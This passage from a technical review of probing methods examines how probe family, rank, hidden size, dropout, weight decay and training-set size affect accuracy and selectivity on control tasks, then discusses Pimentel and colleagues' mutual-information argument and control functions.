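The jump in selectivity above the lowest layer comes mostly from a drop in control accuracy. In Llama 3.1 8B, the linear probe's selectivity rises by 47.5 points in the first quarter of the network, because control accuracy falls by 41.6 points and linguistic accuracy rises by 5.9. The vectors quickly become much less useful for telling words apart and only slightly more useful for identifying inflection.

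Snapshots from the training of Pythia 6.9B show why the control is still worth running. Li and Subramani found that inflection accuracy was already high in the first snapshot, taken after one training step, when the network can have learned almost nothing, but selectivity was clearly lower in the early snapshots than in the later ones. As with Zhang and Bowman's untrained encoders, measuring accuracy alone would have hidden most of the effect of training.

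In the lexeme task, accuracy fell with layer depth, from 85.8 to 50.7 per cent for the linear probe on BERT Base. Selectivity was low throughout, at 9.4 to 13.4 points in that model and close to zero in some languages. Li and Subramani conclude that the high accuracy in early layers mostly reflects surface correlations.

However, the lexeme task is so similar to its control that selectivity would be low in any case and cannot show what the vectors contribute. Both tasks require the probe to recognise a word and produce a label specific to it. The Chinese corpus has 11,184 lexemes and 11,237 word forms, so nearly every form is its own lexeme and the tasks differ in little more than their label names. Accordingly, the linear probe's selectivity on Qwen2.5 1.5B in Chinese was within 0.3 points of zero at every depth, while its accuracy ranged from 67 to 91 per cent.

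### Interpreting the linear separability gap

Li and Subramani compare the two probes by subtracting the linear probe's selectivity from the MLP's, a difference they call the linear separability gap. They take a positive gap to mean that the MLP extracts more of the linguistic signal, and a negative gap to mean that its additional capacity captures spurious correlations instead of linguistic structure. The gap was negative on average for both tasks.

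The selectivity gap equals the MLP's gain in linguistic accuracy minus its gain in control accuracy. Subtracting selectivity from linguistic accuracy in Li and Subramani's tables gives the control accuracies, so we can calculate both gains for each gap.

| Model, task and layer | Linguistic accuracy, linear → MLP (%) | Control accuracy, linear → MLP (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base, English inflection, middle | 97.7 → 98.3 | 42.1 → 56.7 | −14.0 |
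| Llama 3.1 8B, English inflection, middle | 97.4 → 97.7 | 49.2 → 56.3 | −6.8 |
| BERT Base, English lexeme, middle | 66.5 → 80.8 | 53.1 → 73.9 | −6.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, English inflection, lowest | 91.3 → 66.6 | 71.4 → 41.8 | +4.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Turkish lexeme, middle | 87.8 → 63.9 | 87.5 → 51.1 | +12.5 |

In the first three rows, the MLP is more accurate on the linguistic task, and the gap is negative only because control accuracy rises by more. The MLP is therefore better at memorising random labels, but it may not have relied on memorisation to predict inflections or lexemes. The gap would be just as negative if every additional correct answer came from real structure in the vectors.

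The last two rows are worse for Li and Subramani's interpretation. They describe Turkish as an exception where an MLP can extract additional signal, but in the Turkish row the MLP is 23.9 points less accurate than the linear probe on the linguistic task. The gap is positive only because the MLP does even worse on the control task. On the lowest layer of Qwen2.5 1.5B, the MLP loses 24.7 points of linguistic accuracy and still has a positive gap. These MLPs fitted both tasks badly, so a measure that counts a positive gap as better extraction is misleading here.

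The two probes also differ in size. With all 7,848 English lexemes as labels, a linear probe on BERT Base would have about 6 million weights, while the MLP would have about 550,000 because its 64 hidden units act as a bottleneck. It is therefore too simple to say that the MLP has "additional capacity" in the lexeme task.

The training objectives also differ. The linear probe minimises squared error, whereas the MLP minimises cross-entropy, which penalises a low probability for the correct label. Training with squared error often gives poor accuracy on rare classes, which may explain part of the MLP's advantage on them. Averaged over the layers of BERT Base, the linear probe labels 75.9 per cent of superlatives correctly and the MLP 93.9 per cent. The English test set has only 52 superlatives, so this large difference barely affects overall accuracy. Training the linear probe with cross-entropy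 would better isolate the effect of the probe's architecture.

A more direct test of the claim about spurious correlations would split the held-out tokens by whether their word form appeared in the training data. If the MLP's advantage disappeared on new forms, memorisation would be the likely explanation. Li and Subramani's results do support the weaker conclusion that a linear probe is enough to read most English inflection from these models.

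Two studies from 2026 likewise find that an MLP adds little when the probe predicts whether a model's answer is true. Both measure performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), replacing logistic regression with a 128-unit MLP raised AUROC on unseen medical facts by 0.037 on average. The MLP's confidence interval was entirely above the linear probe's in only one of 16 combinations of model and writing style.

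*Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) compared linear and MLP probes on Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5 in English, Hindi and a mixture of both. Across 18 comparisons, the MLP's largest gain over the linear probe was 0.030, while its largest loss was 0.194 (from 0.893 to 0.699), for Mistral on the mixed text. An MLP can approximate any linear probe, so a loss of this size points to a problem in training the MLP and isn't evidence about the vectors. Researchers who report only an MLP risk mistaking such a failure for missing information, which is another reason to train a linear probe as well.

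### Pruning the model instead of adding a classifier

Every MLP probe adds weights that could learn the task. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, tried to avoid this by searching the language model for a subnetwork that performs the linguistic task. A subnetwork is a version of the model with some weights set to zero and the rest unchanged.

The search gives each part of the model an adjustable mask, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the part's weights. Gradient descent adjusts the masks to reduce errors on the linguistic task, while a penalty on the number of non-zero masks pushes many of them to exactly zero. A small classification layer on top of the model learns the labels at the same time. By default there is one mask per neuron, or about 55,000 for BERT Base, whereas the hidden layer of the MLP-1 that Cao and colleagues used for comparison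 has about 1.2 million weights.

They ran both probes on pretrained BERT, on a version with random weights above the word vectors ("reset encoder"), and on a fully random version ("reset all"). They used this comparison instead of control tasks. A good probe should score high on the pretrained model and low on the other two.

| Task and measure | Probe | Pretrained | Reset encoder | Reset all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
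| Part-of-speech tagging (accuracy, %) | Subnetwork | 93.39 | 87.53 | 71.53 |
| Part-of-speech tagging (accuracy, %) | MLP-1 | 90.25 | 86.53 | 69.16 |
| Dependency parsing (labelled attachment score) | Subnetwork | 86.86 | 54.31 | 39.84 |
| Dependency parsing (labelled attachment score) | MLP-1 | 76.65 | 54.09 | 42.81 |
| Named entity recognition (F1) | Subnetwork | 87.94 | 68.09 | 30.83 |
| Named entity recognition (F1) | MLP-1 | 84.80 | 69.35 | 53.25 |

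Labelled attachment score is the share of words assigned the correct head and dependency type. F1 combines the share of names found with the share of proposed names that are correct.

Cao and colleagues summarise their results as showing that the subnetwork probe has higher accuracy on pretrained models and lower accuracy on random ones. Its accuracy on the pretrained model is higher in all three tasks, by ten points in parsing, but its accuracy on random models is lower in only three of the six comparisons. In tagging, it scores higher on both random models. The more relevant comparison is the drop in accuracy from the pretrained model to either random version, which is larger for the subnetwork probe in every task.

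The subnetwork's advantage over the MLP depends on how heavily the search prunes. With the penalty at 125 times its default strength, the subnetwork's tagging accuracy on the pretrained model fell to 84.86 per cent, below the MLP's 90.25 per cent.

Pruning can also teach a network a new task, so a successful subnetwork does not prove that the model already performed the task. Cao and colleagues cite earlier work in which an image classifier learned new tasks through masks alone. They also note that their method can use the whole model, whereas the MLP reads only the final vectors. This may explain part of the ten-point lead in parsing, since the search can switch off later computations that obscure syntactic information. Subnetwork probing can therefore test whether a model contains components that can support a task. Researchers still need a classifier that leaves the vectors unchanged to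 find out what information is available at a particular layer.

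## Setting rank, hidden size, regularisation and training data

What a probe can learn depends only partly on its family. An MLP with a thousand hidden units memorises many more random labels than an MLP with ten. Hewitt and Liang therefore tested six complexity controls, which limit a probe's size or its training. In part-of-speech tagging, reducing an MLP-1 from 1,000 hidden units to 10 lowered its control accuracy by 12.2 points and its linguistic accuracy by only 0.1.

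Hewitt and Liang started from the default settings of their comparison between probe families on ELMo and varied one control at a time.

| Complexity control | Default | Values tried |
|---|---|---|
| Rank (linear and bilinear probes) | 1,000 | 2, 4, 10, 45 for tagging; 5, 10, 50, 100 for dependency edges |
| Hidden units per layer (MLPs) | 1,000 | The same as for rank |
| Dropout probability | 0 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 |
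| Training sentences | 39,832 | 4,000, 400 |
| Weight decay constant | 0 | 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 |
| Maximum number of training steps | 100,000 | 50,000, 25,000, 12,500, 6,000, 3,000, 1,500 |

Each probe has 20 restricted settings besides the default, and each setting needs one run on the real labels and one on the control labels. Training three probes on each of two tasks therefore takes about 250 runs. Hewitt and Liang report that every method of restricting the probe except dropout and early stopping could produce probes that were both accurate and selective, but never over a broad range of settings.

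They then picked one setting by hand for each probe. The table compares these tuned probes with the default and with moderate dropout. Each cell gives linguistic accuracy, control accuracy and selectivity, in that order.

| Task | Probe | Default | Dropout 0.4 | Tuned | Tuned setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging | Linear | 97.2 / 71.2 / 26.0 | 97.1 / 67.3 / 29.8 | 97.0 / 64.0 / 33.0 | Rank 10 |
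| Tagging | MLP-1 | 97.3 / 92.8 / 4.5 | 97.5 / 93.4 / 4.1 | 97.2 / 80.6 / 16.6 | 10 hidden units |
| Tagging | MLP-2 | 97.3 / 93.2 / 4.2 | 97.4 / 94.1 / 3.4 | 97.2 / 81.7 / 15.4 | 10 hidden units per layer |
| Dependency edges | Bilinear | 89.0 / 82.4 / 6.6 | 90.4 / 73.7 / 16.7 | 91.0 / 83.1 / 7.9 | Weight decay 0.01 |
| Dependency edges | MLP-1 | 92.3 / 93.0 / −0.7 | 93.8 / 93.1 / 0.7 | 90.5 / 84.3 / 6.2 | Weight decay 0.1 |
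| Dependency edges | MLP-2 | 93.9 / 92.0 / 1.9 | 94.7 / 93.5 / 1.3 | 92.8 / 89.8 / 3.0 | 50 hidden units per layer |

(Some selectivities differ by 0.1 from the difference between the rounded accuracies. One passage of the paper gives 45 hidden units for the tuned tagging MLPs and weight decay for the tuned dependency MLP-2. The settings above come from the notes to the paper's results, and the Stanford NLP post also names MLPs with 10 hidden units for tagging.)

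### Rank and hidden size

Hewitt and Liang limit the rank of a linear probe's matrix A to ℓ by writing it as a product LR. The matrix R reduces the 1,024 numbers in the vector h to ℓ numbers, and L computes the 45 tag scores from these. At rank 10, the probe must distinguish all 45 tags using only ten weighted sums of the features in h.

Because A has only 45 rows, its rank cannot exceed 45, so neither the default limit of 1,000 nor the setting of 45 restricts the linear probe. The bilinear probe's matrix is 1,024 by 1,024, so all the rank limits tried for dependency edges, from 5 to 100, restrict it considerably.

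In an MLP, the hidden layer creates a similar bottleneck, because the next layer receives only its outputs. One could also limit the rank of an MLP's matrices and keep the hidden layer large. Hewitt and Liang varied the hidden size instead, since anyone who trains an MLP has to choose one.

A bottleneck should hurt memorisation more than it hurts tagging, because real tags follow regularities. A single direction that separates nouns from verbs is useful for thousands of words. No direction is as useful for random labels, because the words that share a label have nothing else in common. A probe with only ten directions therefore has too few to separate words by their random labels.

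The tagging results fit this account. A bottleneck of ten lowered the linear probe's linguistic accuracy by 0.2 points and its control accuracy by 7.2. It lowered the MLPs' linguistic accuracy by 0.1 points and their control accuracy by about 12. For dependency edges, limiting MLP-2 to 50 hidden units per layer lowered its linguistic accuracy by 1.1 points and its control accuracy by 2.2, a much smaller gain in selectivity. Hewitt and Liang conclude that MLP probes with hundreds of hidden units, which were common at the time, are larger than they need to be.

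The right hidden size depends on both the number of labels and the representation. Ten hidden units are enough for 45 tags, many of which are closely related, but would probably be far too few for the thousands of labels in Li and Subramani's lexeme task.

### Dropout

During training, dropout sets each input feature to zero with probability p, making a new random choice each time. Hewitt and Liang also applied it to the output of each hidden layer in their MLP probes. All features and units are active when the probe predicts on held-out text.

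Dropout was the most popular way to regularise probes in 2019, but a rate of 0.4 did not make tagging MLPs more selective. Selectivity fell from 4.5 to 4.1 for MLP-1 and from 4.2 to 3.4 for MLP-2, because both became slightly more accurate on the real labels and gained more on the random ones. Changes this small could be chance, but they show no sign of an improvement. Hewitt and Liang describe dropout in their abstract as ineffective for improving the selectivity of MLPs.

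The same dropout setting raised the linear probe's selectivity from 26.0 to 29.8 and the bilinear probe's from 6.6 to 16.7. The bilinear probe's gain came from an 8.7-point drop in control accuracy and a 1.4-point rise in linguistic accuracy.

Hewitt and Liang do not explain why the families respond so differently. Part of the reason is probably that dropout is meant to reduce overfitting, which is a different problem from memorising words. A probe overfits when it learns details of the training tokens that do not recur in new text, but each word keeps its control label in new text. By training on incomplete vectors, a probe may learn to recognise a word more reliably in new contexts, which would raise its control accuracy. Hewitt and Liang note more generally that regularising a probe until its training and test accuracy are close is not enough to make it selective.

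The linear and bilinear probes need a further explanation, since their control accuracy fell. A linear probe's score for a label is a sum of terms wₖhₖ, where hₖ is a feature of the vector and wₖ its weight. In the usual form of dropout, the surviving features are scaled up by 1/(1 − p), so the score stays the same on average but acquires a variance of

p/(1 − p) × Σ wₖ²hₖ²

Dropout at p = 0.4 zeroes each feature with probability 0.4 during training. If the surviving features are rescaled to keep the average score unchanged, this adds noise to a linear probe's score with a variance of two thirds of the sum of (weight × feature)². Large weights therefore make the score erratic, so training favours small weights spread over many features. This does little harm if a property such as "noun" affects many features at once. But distinguishing one noun from thousands of others may require large weights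 on particular features, which dropout discourages. In the bilinear probe, if dropout acts on the two words' vectors independently, only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 per cent of the feature products survive each training step on average.

An MLP with 1,000 hidden units can avoid this problem because several units can detect the same word from different features, so enough of them still respond when dropout removes the rest. The linear probe has only one weight for each feature and label, so it cannot build redundant detectors.

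This explanation is untested. If spare hidden units let the MLP memorise words despite dropout, then dropout should lower the control accuracy of an MLP with only ten units, but Hewitt and Liang did not combine dropout with a small hidden layer. The strength of dropout also matters, since in their dependency results p = 0.6 made MLP-2 more selective, but not MLP-1.

### Number of training sentences

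Hewitt and Liang reduced the training set to 4,000 and then 400 sentences, about 10 and 1 per cent of the total. They took the idea from Zhang and Bowman, who had used it to distinguish trained from untrained encoders. A probe can learn a general rule from a few examples, but it can learn a word's random label only if that word appears in the training set.

Reducing the training data made tagging probes more selective while keeping them accurate, but it substantially reduced linguistic accuracy for dependency edges. This is probably because identifying a word's head depends on the relation between two words, and 400 sentences contain too few examples of each relation to train a probe with a million weights or more.

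Less training data also lowers control accuracy regardless of the probe's form, because more of the held-out words are missing from the training text. If the share of unseen tokens rises from 5 to 30 per cent, and the most common label still covers 13 per cent of tokens, the highest control accuracy a perfect memoriser can reach falls from 95.65 to 73.9 per cent. A probe that still tags 92 per cent of tokens correctly would then have a selectivity of at least 18.1, even if it had memorised every word it saw. Researchers who compare selectivity across training sets of different sizes should recompute this ceiling for each size.

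In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) provide newer evidence on how much a smaller training set reduces a probe's accuracy. They trained linear probes to predict 16 part-of-speech tags from three layers of the language model Pythia-410M at 19 points during its training. The full probe training set had about 177,000 words.

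| Share of probe training data | Approximate number of words | Median tagging accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 177,000 | 82 |
| 1/4 | 44,000 | 80 |
| 1/16 | 11,000 | 77 |
| 1/64 | 2,800 | 72 |

A loss of ten points at 1/64 of the data is much larger than the two points that Zhang and Bowman's best encoder lost at 1 per cent. However, these medians include snapshots from the start of training. If accuracy rises steadily, the median is the accuracy of the tenth snapshot, taken after 512 of 143,000 training steps. A fully trained Pythia might lose much less. Zhang and Bowman's smallest set also contained more text, about 400 sentences.

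Wang and colleagues mainly wanted to find out how far the model's own training signal lies along the directions that a probe uses. When they trained the probe on 1/64 of the data, this measure's peak was about three times its full-data value (the median of the three layers). When they subtracted the same measure for control probes trained on equally small samples, the peak was only 1.06 times its full-data value. This measure is not selectivity, but the result illustrates why the control probe needs the same reduced training set as the real one. Both probes fit worse with less data, and the subtraction removes much of the resulting distortion.

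### Weight decay and early stopping

Weight decay penalises a probe for large weights. A weight that helps classify many words reduces the training error by more than it adds to the penalty, but a weight that helps with only one rare word may not. The penalty should therefore discourage memorisation more than it discourages learning a general rule.

In the dependency task, a weight decay of 0.1 lowered MLP-1's control accuracy from 93.0 to 84.3 and its linguistic accuracy from 92.3 to 90.5, so selectivity rose from −0.7 to 6.2. Some settings also produced accurate and selective probes for tagging, but Hewitt and Liang found it unclear in advance which value to use.

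The tuned bilinear probe, by contrast, gained 2.0 points of linguistic accuracy and 0.7 points of control accuracy with a weight decay of 0.01. It became more selective because it predicted real heads better, even though it also memorised slightly more. Hewitt and Liang write that in all cases the right choice of probe was considerably more selective than dropout or no regularisation, but their own figures for the bilinear probe contradict this. Dropout gave it a selectivity of 16.7, against 7.9 for the tuned version, with accuracy 0.6 points lower.

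A weight decay constant does not transfer well from one study to another. Hewitt and Liang did not adjust it for batch size, the number of examples the probe processes per training step, so the same constant can be a stronger or weaker penalty in other code. Searching over several powers of ten is safer than copying 0.1.

Early stopping limits how long the probe trains. By default, Hewitt and Liang halved the learning rate whenever an epoch (a full pass through the training data) failed to lower the error on the development set, and stopped after four such epochs in a row. They then imposed limits ranging from 1,500 to 50,000 steps. Since 100,000 steps is about 40 epochs, the shortest run covered just over half the training text.

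Early stopping could improve selectivity if a probe learns general patterns before individual words. In tagging, it had little effect, perhaps because common words occur hundreds of times even in half an epoch, so a probe can learn their control labels early. For dependency edges, early stopping did make the MLPs more selective, which doesn't quite fit Hewitt and Liang's summary that the method did not work.

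### Parameter counts and control accuracy

It would be convenient if a researcher could predict memorisation from the number of a probe's parameters, meaning its weights and constants. For vectors with d dimensions, K labels and ℓ hidden units, the counts are:

- full linear probe: dK + K
- linear probe of rank ℓ: dℓ + ℓK + K
- MLP-1: dℓ + ℓ + ℓK + K

For tagging with ELMo's vectors, this gives the following figures.

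| Tagging probe | Parameters | Control accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, rank 10 | 10,735 | 64.0 |
| MLP-1, 10 hidden units | 10,745 | 80.6 |
| Linear, full rank | 46,125 | 71.2 |
| MLP-1, 1,000 hidden units | 1,070,045 | 92.8 |

Within each family, the larger probe memorises more, but parameter count is a poor guide to memorisation across families. The tuned MLP-1 has ten more parameters than the rank-10 linear probe, yet its control accuracy is 16.6 points higher. Its control accuracy is also 9.4 points higher than the full linear probe's, with less than a quarter of the parameters. If the tuned MLP-1 actually had 45 hidden units, it would have 48,195 parameters and still memorise much more than a linear probe of almost the same size.

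The two smallest probes differ almost only in the ReLU between their layers. A linear probe assigns each label to a single convex region, so any vector between two "noun" vectors is also labelled a noun. This suits real tags if the model places similar words together. In an MLP-1 with ten hidden units, each unit is either zero or active, which allows up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns of activity, each with its own linear rule. The probe can therefore assign the same label to several separate regions. Random labels require this because they give unrelated words the same label.

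The parameter count also doesn't reflect the effect of any method of limiting the probe that leaves its size unchanged. The bilinear probe is the same size with and without dropout, but its control accuracy is 73.7 per cent in one case and 82.4 in the other. Nor does a higher count always mean a more expressive probe. If the linear probe's matrix is stored as a product LR with ℓ = 1,000, the probe has about 1.07 million parameters but can compute nothing that the version with 46,125 cannot.

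### A larger sweep on multilingual BERT

Hewitt and Liang's settings come from one model and one English corpus. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, ran a broader search on multilingual BERT. Their probes tagged parts of speech in English, French and Spanish, with 15 to 17 tags per language.

One study trained over 10,000 probe configurations, varying the number of layers and hidden units, the learning rate, the weight decay and the maximum number of training steps. It averaged each configuration's results over four random starts. It judged the probes by both selectivity and the information gain proposed by Pimentel and colleagues, and the two measures led to much the same practical advice.

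Smaller probes were generally better, but the smallest were not always the best. Without weight decay, MLPs with one hidden layer of 40 to 80 units did better than simpler probes, including those with no hidden layer. A small weight decay, such as 0.01, helped more than a large one. Stopping before 24,000 steps (about four epochs) could make a probe worse, and training for much longer improved it little.

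The result on hidden units differs from Hewitt and Liang's, where the linear probe was by far the most selective for tagging. This may be because multilingual BERT represents parts of speech less linearly than ELMo. The experiments also differed in other ways, including the number of tags and how the random labels were drawn. Zhu and Rudzicz drew them uniformly, which inflates the selectivity of accurate probes. They do not say whether all tokens of a word type shared a label, but the general advantage of smaller probes suggests the tokens did, since control accuracy would otherwise have stayed near chance at every size.

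Zhu and Rudzicz's figure of 24,000 steps is also specific to their set-up. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, the same number of steps would cover nearly ten epochs. Zhu and Rudzicz used only learning rates of 0.0001 or lower, whereas Wang and colleagues trained for ten epochs at 0.001. A probe that learns slowly needs more steps, so a low score after a short run may only mean that training was incomplete.

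### Selecting a setting

A researcher who simply maximised selectivity could end up with a very weak probe. One that scored 80 per cent on the real labels and 40 on the control would have a selectivity of 40, higher than any tagging probe in Hewitt and Liang's table, but it would miss one tag in five. It is better to decide first how much accuracy to give up:

1. Train every candidate on the linguistic task and on the control task, with the same control labels throughout.
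2. Find the highest linguistic accuracy among the candidates.
3. Subtract a tolerated loss and discard the candidates that fall below the result.
4. Choose the most selective of those that remain.

For dependency edges, the nine probes in the table can serve as candidates. The most accurate is MLP-2 with dropout, at 94.7 per cent. If a loss of 2 points is acceptable, a probe must reach 92.7 per cent. Both MLPs with dropout do so, as do the default and tuned versions of MLP-2. The tuned MLP-2 is the most selective of these four, at 3.0. The same procedure gives different answers for other tolerances and for tagging.

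| Task | Tolerated loss (points) | Lowest accuracy allowed (%) | Probe selected | Accuracy (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency edges | 1 | 93.7 | MLP-2, default | 93.9 | 1.9 |
| Dependency edges | 2 | 92.7 | MLP-2, 50 hidden units | 92.8 | 3.0 |
| Dependency edges | 5 | 89.7 | Bilinear, dropout 0.4 | 90.4 | 16.7 |
| Tagging | 0.1 | 97.4 | MLP-1, dropout 0.4 | 97.5 | 4.1 |
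| Tagging | 0.5 | 97.0 | Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 33.0 |

In tagging, giving up half a point of accuracy raises selectivity by almost 29 points, so the more selective probe is an easy choice. For dependency edges, a large gain in selectivity requires giving up more than four points of accuracy, and some of that accuracy may come from syntactic information that a bilinear probe cannot extract. A researcher who wants to know whether such information exists should keep the tolerance small and accept a less selective probe.

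Researchers should fix the tolerance before they know the results, because the answer depends heavily on it. It should be no smaller than the variation between repeated runs, which they can measure by training each probe from several random starts. It should also be smaller than any difference between representations that the study is meant to detect, since the procedure might otherwise discard the information that distinguishes them.

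Hewitt and Liang used the development set to adjust the learning rate, choose the settings and report the scores. Choosing the best of many settings on the same data used to report its score makes that setting look slightly better than it is. The effect could matter for a difference of one point but hardly matters for one of 12. Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing the setting on the development set and reporting both accuracies on a separate test set.

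Hewitt and Liang recommend linear and bilinear probes partly because these were fairly selective without tuning. But Wang and colleagues, using linear probes with fixed settings, found negative selectivity for two of their syntactic tasks at every snapshot of both Pythia models they studied. The tasks were predicting the distance and direction from a word to its head and predicting the word's depth in the syntax tree. They attribute this to word identity being easier to read from Pythia's vectors than either property. Tuning might reduce the memorisation, but it cannot make the real task as easy as the control.

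## Deciding whether to limit the probe at all

Limiting a probe makes sense only if a weaker probe can reveal something that a stronger one cannot. Pimentel and colleagues argue that it can't, because they use probes to estimate the mutual information between a representation and a linguistic property, and the best-performing probe gives the best estimate, however complex it is. Their argument is valid for mutual information. But they also prove that a sentence's vectors contain exactly as much information about the property as the sentence itself, so mutual information cannot show what a language model has learned. Researchers who want to know that have to limit the probe's form or its training data.

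### Entropy, cross-entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If a tag T has the value t with probability p(t), its entropy is

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

A tag that is equally likely to be noun or verb has an entropy of 1 bit, and a tag that is always noun has an entropy of 0.

Suppose a representation R has only two possible values, a and b, which are equally common. Nine in ten tokens with the value a are nouns, and nine in ten with the value b are verbs. Without R, the uncertainty about the tag is 1 bit. With R, it is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.469 bits, which is the conditional entropy H(T|R). Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty:

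I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R) = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits

Researchers do not know the true probabilities p, so they have to use the probabilities q that a probe produces. The probe's cross-entropy, H_q(T|R), is the average of −log₂ q(t|r), where q(t|r) is the probability the probe assigns to the correct label. The four probes below all choose noun for a and verb for b, so each is 90 per cent accurate, but they differ in confidence.

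| Probability given to the chosen tag | Accuracy (%) | Cross-entropy (bits) | H(T) minus cross-entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 90 | 0.637 | 0.363 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| 0.999 | 90 | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| 0.9999 | 90 | 1.329 | −0.329 |

Cross-entropy is lowest when the probe's confidence matches the true frequency of 0.9. The last probe is so overconfident that its cross-entropy is higher than that of a probe that ignores R and gives each tag a probability of 0.5.

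### The case for the best available probe

A probe's cross-entropy exceeds the true conditional entropy by an amount called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones:

H_q(T|R) = H(T|R) + KL(p‖q)

For the first probe in the table, this is 0.637 = 0.469 + 0.168. The divergence is never negative, so substituting H_q(T|R) for H(T|R) in the definition of mutual information can only lower the result:

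I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T|R)

Pimentel and colleagues base their advice on this bound. By their English figures, given earlier, BERT's vectors hold at least 3.61 − 0.23 = 3.38 bits of information about the part-of-speech tag. A weaker probe with a cross-entropy of 0.50 would give a bound of 3.11 bits, which is also true but less informative. (All these figures are estimates from a finite sample, so the bound is approximate in practice.)

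On this view, Hewitt and Liang's distinction between a representation that encodes linguistic structure and a probe that has learned the task is a false dichotomy. A probe that has learned the task well predicts probabilities close to the true ones, which a good estimate of mutual information requires.

They also object to penalising memorisation, because knowing a language involves memorising as well as generalising, most obviously when a child learns words. Choosing probes for their selectivity favours those that memorise badly. Speakers do memorise, but a control task penalises memorisation by the probe, not by the language model. The objection is stronger if a model stores a property separately for each word, with no pattern across words, because a selective probe would then miss it. But an expressive probe could not show whether the model stores the property either, because its score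 would be equally high if the knowledge came only from the training labels.

### Why the vectors hold no more information than the sentence

Pimentel and colleagues then prove that contextual vectors hold exactly as much information about a linguistic task as the original sentence. They rely on the data-processing inequality, the theorem that applying a function to data can never increase the data's mutual information with anything else. Let S be a sentence and BERT(S) its sequence of vectors.

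1. BERT(S) is a function of S, so I(T;S) ≥ I(T;BERT(S)).
2. If different sentences always have different vectors, an inverse function recovers S from BERT(S), so I(T;BERT(S)) ≥ I(T;S).
3. Both can hold only if I(T;BERT(S)) = I(T;S).

The second step depends on different sentences having different vectors. Pimentel and colleagues consider this a mild assumption, since there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many possible vectors. Counting alone does not rule out an encoder that maps two sentences to the same vector. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that decoder-only transformers with standard random initialisation and training give different prompts different final vectors with probability one. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts with the same vector.

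In a decoder-only model, each word's vector depends only on that word and the words before it. In "love is blind", the vector for "love" cannot reflect the later words that show it is a noun. A single token's vector can therefore hold less information than the sentence, although the vectors of all the sentence's tokens together hold at least as much.

The proof by Nikolaou and colleagues also applies to untrained networks with random weights. An untrained transformer's vectors for a sentence therefore hold as much mutual information about the sentence's parts of speech as a trained transformer's, so mutual information cannot show whether training taught the model any grammar.

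Mutual information also does not measure how hard the inverse function is to compute. Nikolaou and colleagues recover a text one token at a time by running the model on candidate tokens until one produces the observed vector. This requires the model and the vector at every position. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also notes that recovery has a single correct answer, which is difficult to compute efficiently. A probe has to learn any such function from the labels in a treebank.

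Pimentel and colleagues accept that researchers would learn about the language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the representation. They suggest that researchers instead find a rigorous definition of ease of extraction. Accepting this weakens their advice to choose the best-performing probe, since that probe gives the tightest estimate of a quantity that is the same for every model that preserves the sentence.

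### Control functions and gain

In place of control tasks, Pimentel and colleagues propose control functions. A control function c leaves the labels unchanged and replaces a token's contextual vector with a static vector for its word type. The gain is the information that this replacement loses:

gain = I(T;R) − I(T;c(R)) = H(T|c(R)) − H(T|R)

To estimate it, they train one probe on the static vectors and another on the contextual ones, then subtract the contextual probe's cross-entropy from the static probe's.

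They did this for multilingual BERT in eleven languages, on part-of-speech tagging and dependency labelling. In dependency labelling, the probe receives the vectors of a word and its head and predicts their grammatical relation. Following their own advice, they trained 50 deep MLPs with different settings for each estimate and kept the one with the lowest cross-entropy on validation data. The static vectors in the table below come from fastText. Cross-entropies and gains are in bits. Because of rounding, some gains differ by 0.01 from the difference between the cross-entropies shown.

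| Language | Training words for tagging | Tagging cross-entropy, BERT / fastText | Tagging gain | Labelling cross-entropy, BERT / fastText | Labelling gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 73,000 | 0.36 / 0.29 | −0.06 | 0.62 / 0.75 | 0.13 |
| Czech | 1,173,000 | 0.10 / 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.42 / 0.59 | 0.17 |
| English | 204,000 | 0.23 / 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.45 / 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Finnish | 163,000 | 0.25 / 0.19 | −0.06 | 0.62 / 0.72 | 0.10 |
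| Indonesian | 97,000 | 0.38 / 0.35 | −0.03 | 0.77 / 1.13 | 0.36 |
| Korean | 296,000 | 0.33 / 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.40 / 0.76 | 0.36 |
| Marathi | 3,000 | 0.76 / 0.90 | 0.14 | 1.39 / 1.65 | 0.26 |
| Tamil | 6,000 | 0.58 / 0.47 | −0.11 | 1.17 / 1.23 | 0.06 |
| Telugu | 5,000 | 0.42 / 0.42 | −0.00 | 1.09 / 1.31 | 0.23 |
| Turkish | 38,000 | 0.36 / 0.23 | −0.13 | 1.12 / 1.17 | 0.05 |
| Urdu | 109,000 | 0.32 / 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.63 / 0.93 | 0.30 |

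In tagging, BERT did better than fastText in only five of the eleven languages, and its largest gain was 8.8 per cent of the tag's entropy, in Korean. In dependency labelling, it did better in all eleven, and its largest gain was 12.2 per cent, in English. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that BERT does not seem to encode much more about syntax than a simple baseline.

These percentages make BERT's contribution look small because they are shares of the total entropy, and word identity alone removes most of that entropy. In English dependency labelling, fastText leaves 1.00 bit of uncertainty and BERT leaves 0.45, so BERT removes more than half of what remained. Accuracy rises from 78 per cent with fastText to 91 per cent with BERT.

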